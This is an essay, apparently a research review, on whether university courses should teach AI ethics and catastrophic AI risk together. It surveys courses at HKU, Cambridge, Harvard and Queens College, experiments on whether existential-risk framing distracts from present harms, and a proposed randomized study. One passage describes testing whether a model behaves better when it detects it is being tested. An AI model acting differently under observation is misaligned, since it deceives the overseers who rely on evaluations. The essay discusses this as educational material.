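One core course covers the technical basis of AI. Another covers ethics, including fairness, privacy and the abuse of automated decisions, so every student studies present harms. The five sample questions for the third, "The Nature of AI", include how likely AGI is and whether people should worry about an AI singularity, when AI starts to improve itself faster than people can follow. Students also consider whether such risks are too opaque or distant to be worth thinking about.

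This question nearly meets the strict rule, but Hong Kong's students could spend the time on whether a singularity is possible without discussing what it might do to people. If the question took a fifth of a nine-credit course, it would account for 1.8 of the degree's 60 credits, or 3%. That is very little, but the published plan of Cambridge's core module has no comparable question.

The main teaching on catastrophic risk is optional. According to HKU's *Programme Information*, the elective "AI Safety and Security" covers interpretability, alignment, human oversight and the control of AI that might seek power. It is one of 17 electives, not all of which run every year. If all 17 ran and students chose three at random, 82% would not take it. Two other electives are partly relevant. One may cover the metaphysics of AI risk, and the other covers the alignment problem. Under the same assumptions,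 54% of students would take none of the three.

The degree adds existential risk to a full ethics programme, but the compulsory part on that topic is small. Students develop their portfolios from work in their other courses, so someone who didn't take the safety elective could write entirely about present harms.

Another Hong Kong degree, the MA in AI and the Future, may go further. The Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre and the philosophy department at Lingnan University jointly host it. Lingnan University's *MA in AI & the Future Programme Brochure* describes a mixture of philosophy, computer science, logic, psychology and literature, with attention to ethical and social issues. The centre's name suggests an interest in catastrophe, but it does not show how much students must study the subject.

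### What fits into one session

Two hours is enough to teach the structure of an argument. After reading "AI Survival Stories", students could each estimate the chance that each of the four layers of safety works, multiply the chances of failure and compare results. Very different beliefs can produce the same result. Someone who gives every layer a 50% chance of working arrives at a 6.25% risk, and so does someone who gives the first three layers no chance but oversight a 93.75% chance. The second person should care far more about monitoring AI.

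An ethics course also prepares students for parts of the debate that engineers may consider only briefly. Before the lecture on existential threats, Exeter's students discuss whether AI systems can have minds, know things or act as moral agents. These discussions should help them ask whether a machine can have a goal, and whether a dangerous system would need one in any deep sense, since a chess program can beat people without wanting to win.

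A single session cannot give students a good basis for the four estimates. To judge alignment, they need to know how developers train models and how the results go wrong, which Oxford's technical safety course spent several days on. To judge a ban, they need some history of arms control. Without this background, they will mostly put numbers on their first impressions, and the precision of a figure such as 21.6% may give them false confidence.

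The only required text for the Exeter lecture is the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, in which they deliberately put the burden of proof on people who expect humanity to survive. This is a useful corrective if students assume that everything will be fine, but a student who reads nothing else may not notice that the burden could lie on the other side. Adding Vredenburgh's short reply would give students an objection and a reason to return to the earlier classes on trust and discrimination.

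## What combined teaching does for students

The first reason to teach AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk together is that they share methods. For example, students can study both discrimination and deception by changing one feature of a model's input and comparing the results. To test whether a hiring model treats men and women differently, they can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the scores. To test whether a model behaves better when it detects a test, they can give it pairs of tasks that differ only in the clues that it is being tested.

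Both kinds of auditor also need to know that a model can pass every test and still make serious errors in use. A model that makes no serious errors in 1,000 independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all the trials about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would make about 3,000 serious errors in a million uses. A benefits office might be able to correct 3,000 wrongly rejected claims, but a single working recipe for a pandemic virus could lead to a catastrophe.

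Sharing this material saves time. If two separate five-session courses each spend two sessions on how models work and how to test them, a merged ten-session course can teach those sessions once and use the other two for different subjects. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* already puts capability tests, auditing and the measurement of bias under one heading. But teachers still have to connect the technical material to specific harms. Among the six courses that Zare and colleagues analysed, some linked harms to choices about data, design or testing, while others criticised whole platforms without always tracing the harm to such choices.

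The two agendas may also be connected in substance, as Vredenburgh's argument about accumulating risks suggests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that today's AI can magnify existential risks from other sources. For example, software that spreads false rumours might make it harder for two nuclear powers to calm a crisis. An ethicist could accept this and still object to the emphasis on existential risk, since discrimination is wrong whether or not it makes extinction more likely.

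Students who know both literatures should also be better at disagreeing. In the Princeton seminar, debates about papers made up 35% of the grade. Each student joined two panels and could be the neutral presenter on only one, so everyone had to attack or defend a paper at least once. CFI also uses "anti-debates", in which students try to reach the truth together rather than win.

The most practical argument for combined teaching is that it opens up a wider range of careers, since many graduates will have to weigh both ethical and catastrophic AI risks at work. The evidence for this comes mostly from a few graduates' own accounts.

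### Shallow coverage and crowded timetables

Boaz Barak, who taught Harvard's AI safety course, called it a "tasting menu" in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* and acknowledged that many of its topics deserved a course of their own. Adding a second agenda to a course leaves even less time for each topic, but assessed work can still provide depth. Barak's students had to recreate a published safety result and then write a research paper of five to ten pages, so each of them studied at least one subject closely. This defence of breadth works better for a single course than for a whole degree, which has enough time for depth in class too.

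Critics also fear that attention to catastrophe will crowd out present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, cites a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and a *Washington Post* piece on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". In teaching, part of the concern is limited time, because an hour spent on extinction can't be spent on bias. Students lose much less if that hour replaces a third session on fairness than if it replaces the only one, and a department can set a minimum amount of teaching time for each agenda.

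Teaching about present harms can also displace teaching about catastrophic risk. When a group exercise overran at Harvard, Barak moved the material on catastrophic risks to a later class. A reader of *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the course's head teaching assistant, had a more serious worry that teachers close to AI companies might dismiss the danger of systems that improve themselves and concentrate on short-term harms that could embarrass the companies. Another reader replied that such ties need not be a problem if the teacher makes clear how controversial they are. The same minimum would protect teaching about catastrophic risk, though it could not ensure that a teacher treated the subject fairly.

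### A philosophy course with a familiar reading list

A third objection is that courses on catastrophic risk draw their readings from a small group of like-minded authors, a concern that also appears in CS120's statement on authorship. An undergraduate course at Queens College, part of the City University of New York, shows how hard this is to avoid. Eleni Angelou designed it for the philosophy department in 2023. According to *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, it combined philosophy, AI safety, and science, technology and society studies, which examine how technologies and societies shape each other. She wanted an introduction that did not simply copy the safety field's standard online curriculum.

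| Part | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Introduction to AI | 3 |
| AI and the future of humanity | 4 |
| The basics of AI safety | 2 |
| Singularity and consciousness | 2 |
| Ethical questions | 2 |
| Technical alignment and governance | 2 |

Nick Bostrom still appeared in four of the 15 weeks, and the reading list also included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, all prominent in the debate about existential risk. The list included much less on the social study of technology. The clearest example was a chapter on risk and responsibility by Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar in the field. One reading classified the risks of language models, including discrimination, but no week had bias, privacy or work in its title.

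Later authors often respond to Bostrom, and students need to read him to follow those responses. This is a good reason to assign him, but a weaker reason to assign him four times. When Angelou posted the plan online, one reader suggested adding David Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis to the week on that subject. Adding a second literature can make a course less one-sided, but only if the readings include some of its authors who disagree with the first.

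The course was still running in spring 2025, but by then it was online and students worked through it in their own time (Angelou, 2025, *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Spring 2025*). That format gives students less opportunity to argue with each other live.

### Testing the crowding-out claim with headlines

The best experimental evidence on crowding out comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, whom they recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced by gender and ideology:

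| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

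Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later studies. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some false positives by chance, so they adjusted the P values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a result. The table gives the estimated effects of the existential-risk headlines, with adjusted P values in brackets.

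| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | Not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | Not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

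The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously without consistently reducing their concern about immediate harms. In Study 3, all groups still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The only warning sign is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. Study 3 did not reproduce it. The unadjusted P value in Study 3 was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. Study 3 was larger, and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The experiments are good evidence against a large loss of concern, though a small one remains possible.

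These findings are less informative about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the claim about institutional distraction into two steps: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and these distract from present harms. The first step is doubtful, since the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry.

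Grants to universities raise a similar question. After reading the Harvard teaching assistant's account, a grantmaker invited other universities to run the seminar and said help with administrative costs might be available. Such a grant could fund a course that would not otherwise exist, or it could lead a department to use its only open slot for safety instead of ethics. A survey of individuals could not show which happens more often.

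### From five headlines to a term

How people respond to headlines is weak evidence of how students respond to teaching. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, while Stanford's "Governing Artificial Intelligence" had 30 hours of lectures. A teacher also chooses the readings, sets the marks and gets to know the students over several months. A teacher's message might therefore be far more persuasive than a headline, or it might be less persuasive because students can ask questions and hear their classmates object.

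Hoes and Gilardi did not test a combined presentation, because no group in their experiments read about both existential and immediate risks. Their headlines also did not displace other news, whereas a class on one subject takes time from another. A rating of concern does not show whether someone can audit a model or what dissertation subject they will choose.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to a class. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would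 cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Gave a higher probability afterwards | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | −4 points |

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change because people chose from wide bands; the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience had chosen to attend, Soares both spoke at the event and co-wrote the study, and there was no control group. Only 13 of the 89 were students. Still, teachers have reason to be careful, because newcomers moved most and became more confident. A first class on existential risk may shape students' views before they know enough to question it. Kestin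 and Soares did not ask about present harms, so their survey cannot show whether concern about those fell.

### What Cambridge students said

The University of Cambridge's *Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms* includes testimonials from three students in the 2023–24 year of the ethics MPhil. The best known outcome is that of Jai Patel, who had expected to wait many years for a career in AI but by May 2024 had secured a full-time job at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models. Patel credited the contacts made on the course and "the signal of the masters programme".

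The institute may have valued what Patel had learned about both agendas, or it may have taken a place at Cambridge as evidence of ability. Either way, the testimonial suggests that a graduate can go into safety work despite the MPhil's compulsory focus on ethics.

Joseph Fennell's account is more about the teaching. Fennell said the core lectures, the evaluation elective and a module on human-centred design were good preparation for work in consultancy, governance, policy, evaluation or auditing. The list includes both AI ethics and testing, as supporters of shared methods would hope. Fennell also warned applicants that the course taught little about law and regulation.

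Both students already had relevant interests when they started the degree. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms (ADA)* lists the interests of 27 students at the start of that year. Patel was already "serious about AI governance", and Fennell had completed a fellowship on technical alignment. Only three of the 27, including Fennell, clearly mentioned alignment or extreme risks, while more than half named subjects such as bias, inequality, privacy or accountability. Patel and Fennell, who said the most about careers in safety or evaluation, may therefore have done similar work without the degree.

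Further selection takes place after students arrive. Satisfied students are more likely to write a testimonial, and a university is more likely to print a flattering one. CFI's current recruitment page shows this. It still gives Patel's job but omits Patel's remark about being lucky to be able to afford the course and probably returning to a traditional career otherwise. It also replaces Fennell's warning with a testimonial from a later student, Mathilda Mulert, who says that the freedom to research anything led to wanting to do a PhD. The jobs of a whole year's graduates would be much better evidence, but CFI does not publish them.

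### What teachers and course surveys add

*Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, which Angelou wrote before teaching the Queens College course for the fourth time, lists five ways that safety teaching can go wrong. Students may feel that alignment is hopeless, learn the ideas without any of their history, get more excited about building powerful AI, or finish with no idea what to do next. They may also ask why the class is not about sexist or racist algorithms. Angelou had seen little of this in practice, so the list is mostly a forecast.

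Angelou answers the question about sexist and racist algorithms by describing them as misaligned systems that already exist. This description fits a hiring model that rejects women although its owner wants a fair one, but not a model whose owner wants to reject women, because that model does what its owner intends. Students need ideas from ethics and law to explain what is wrong in the second case.

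Stanford's "Preventing Human Extinction" is designed to deal with hopelessness. Paul Edwards said in Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020) that its teachers never discuss only the problem. The course drew almost 100 first-year students in 2019, when the teachers had expected 40. One of the students said it had led to an interest in AI. The university's own news service chose these examples, and the course is for undergraduates.

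The official evaluation of Barak's course (Harvard, 2025) is the most candid source and includes anonymous complaints. Of the 65 students, 44 responded, though fewer answered each question. Eighteen of the 32 who answered said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". One student, who had arrived interested in bias, privacy and environmental effects, said the course had clarified how technical research relates to those concerns. This comment is the closest the evaluation comes to direct support for combined teaching.

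Another student wrote that the course took the industry's safety research "as gospel" and left too little time for argument, partly because the staff put recordings of nearly every class on YouTube. But 27 of 29 students felt comfortable expressing controversial views. Both accounts could be accurate, since students who share the course's assumptions have less reason to feel uncomfortable.

### Measurements before and after teaching

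Surveys at the end of a course cannot show how much students have changed. In the course Phan and colleagues taught at the Japanese university, 19 of the 35 students answered the survey, and 16 of those 19 felt they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety. But nobody tested the class at the start, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the gains to the course.

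Other researchers have measured people twice, mostly on ethics or general AI skills:

- *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) tested whether ethics modules inside ordinary computing courses affected attitudes that its researchers considered important for responsible design. They called it an early step.
- *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) tested students' awareness of AI harms before and after they used a public database of AI failures. Only 30 students completed both questionnaires, and it notes that small samples are common in this field.
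- *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) measured ethical sensitivity before and after discussions in 15 small groups that included AI agents. Scores rose by 1.43 standard deviations for noticing ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences, both very large effects.
- *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) compared students' confidence in weeks 1 and 13. It had no control group and makes no causal claim.

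Large gains measured straight after a discussion may fade, and people who answer the same questions twice can often guess what the researchers hope to see. None of these studies compared a combined course with a specialised one, or measured concern about present harms and catastrophic risk together. A better study could reuse some of their questions.

### A study that could settle the question

The most informative study would compare three versions of one course: one on AI ethics, one on catastrophic risk and one on both. The versions would have the same hours, similar teachers and the same kinds of assessment. Researchers would assign students at random, because those who choose a combined course probably already differ from other students.

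| What to measure | How | When |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A test with equal parts on each agenda | Start, end and one year later |
| Concern | Ratings of likelihood and impact for both kinds of harm | Start, end and one year later |
| Practical skill | A plan for auditing an unfamiliar system, which markers grade without knowing the version | Start and end |
| Understanding of disagreement | A summary of an opposing view, which people who hold that view grade for accuracy | Start and end |
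| Later choices | Dissertation subjects and jobs | One and three years later |

The number of students needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, each version needs about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² students, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. For *d* = 0.3, a fairly small effect, that is about 175. If scores from the start of the course have a correlation of 0.6 with the final ones, adjusting for them reduces this number by 36%, to 112.

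Classmates influence each other, however, so 25 students in one class provide less information than 25 students from different classes. If 5% of the variation in scores lies between classes, the number of students needed for each version rises by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, to about 246. The study would therefore need ten classes of 25 for each version, or 750 students in all, plus extra to allow for those who do not answer later surveys. No single centre teaches that many, so several universities would have to pool their classes over a few years.

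Researchers would also have to decide in advance how much crowding out is acceptable, because failing to find a loss does not prove there is none, especially with few students. They could set a limit of 0.3 standard deviations and test whether the results rule out a larger loss on either agenda. If combined teaching causes no loss, about the same number of students would give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss above that limit.

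Courses that turn students away could take a simpler first step. Harvard's course received 274 expressions of interest for about 70 places, and staff selected students by a preliminary assignment, interest and background. A lottery among qualified applicants would have created a control group with little extra work. Even if all 274 had qualified and answered the surveys, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Because the control group would have spent the term on various other things, the comparison would show whether the teaching changed students, but not whether a combined course works better than two separate ones.
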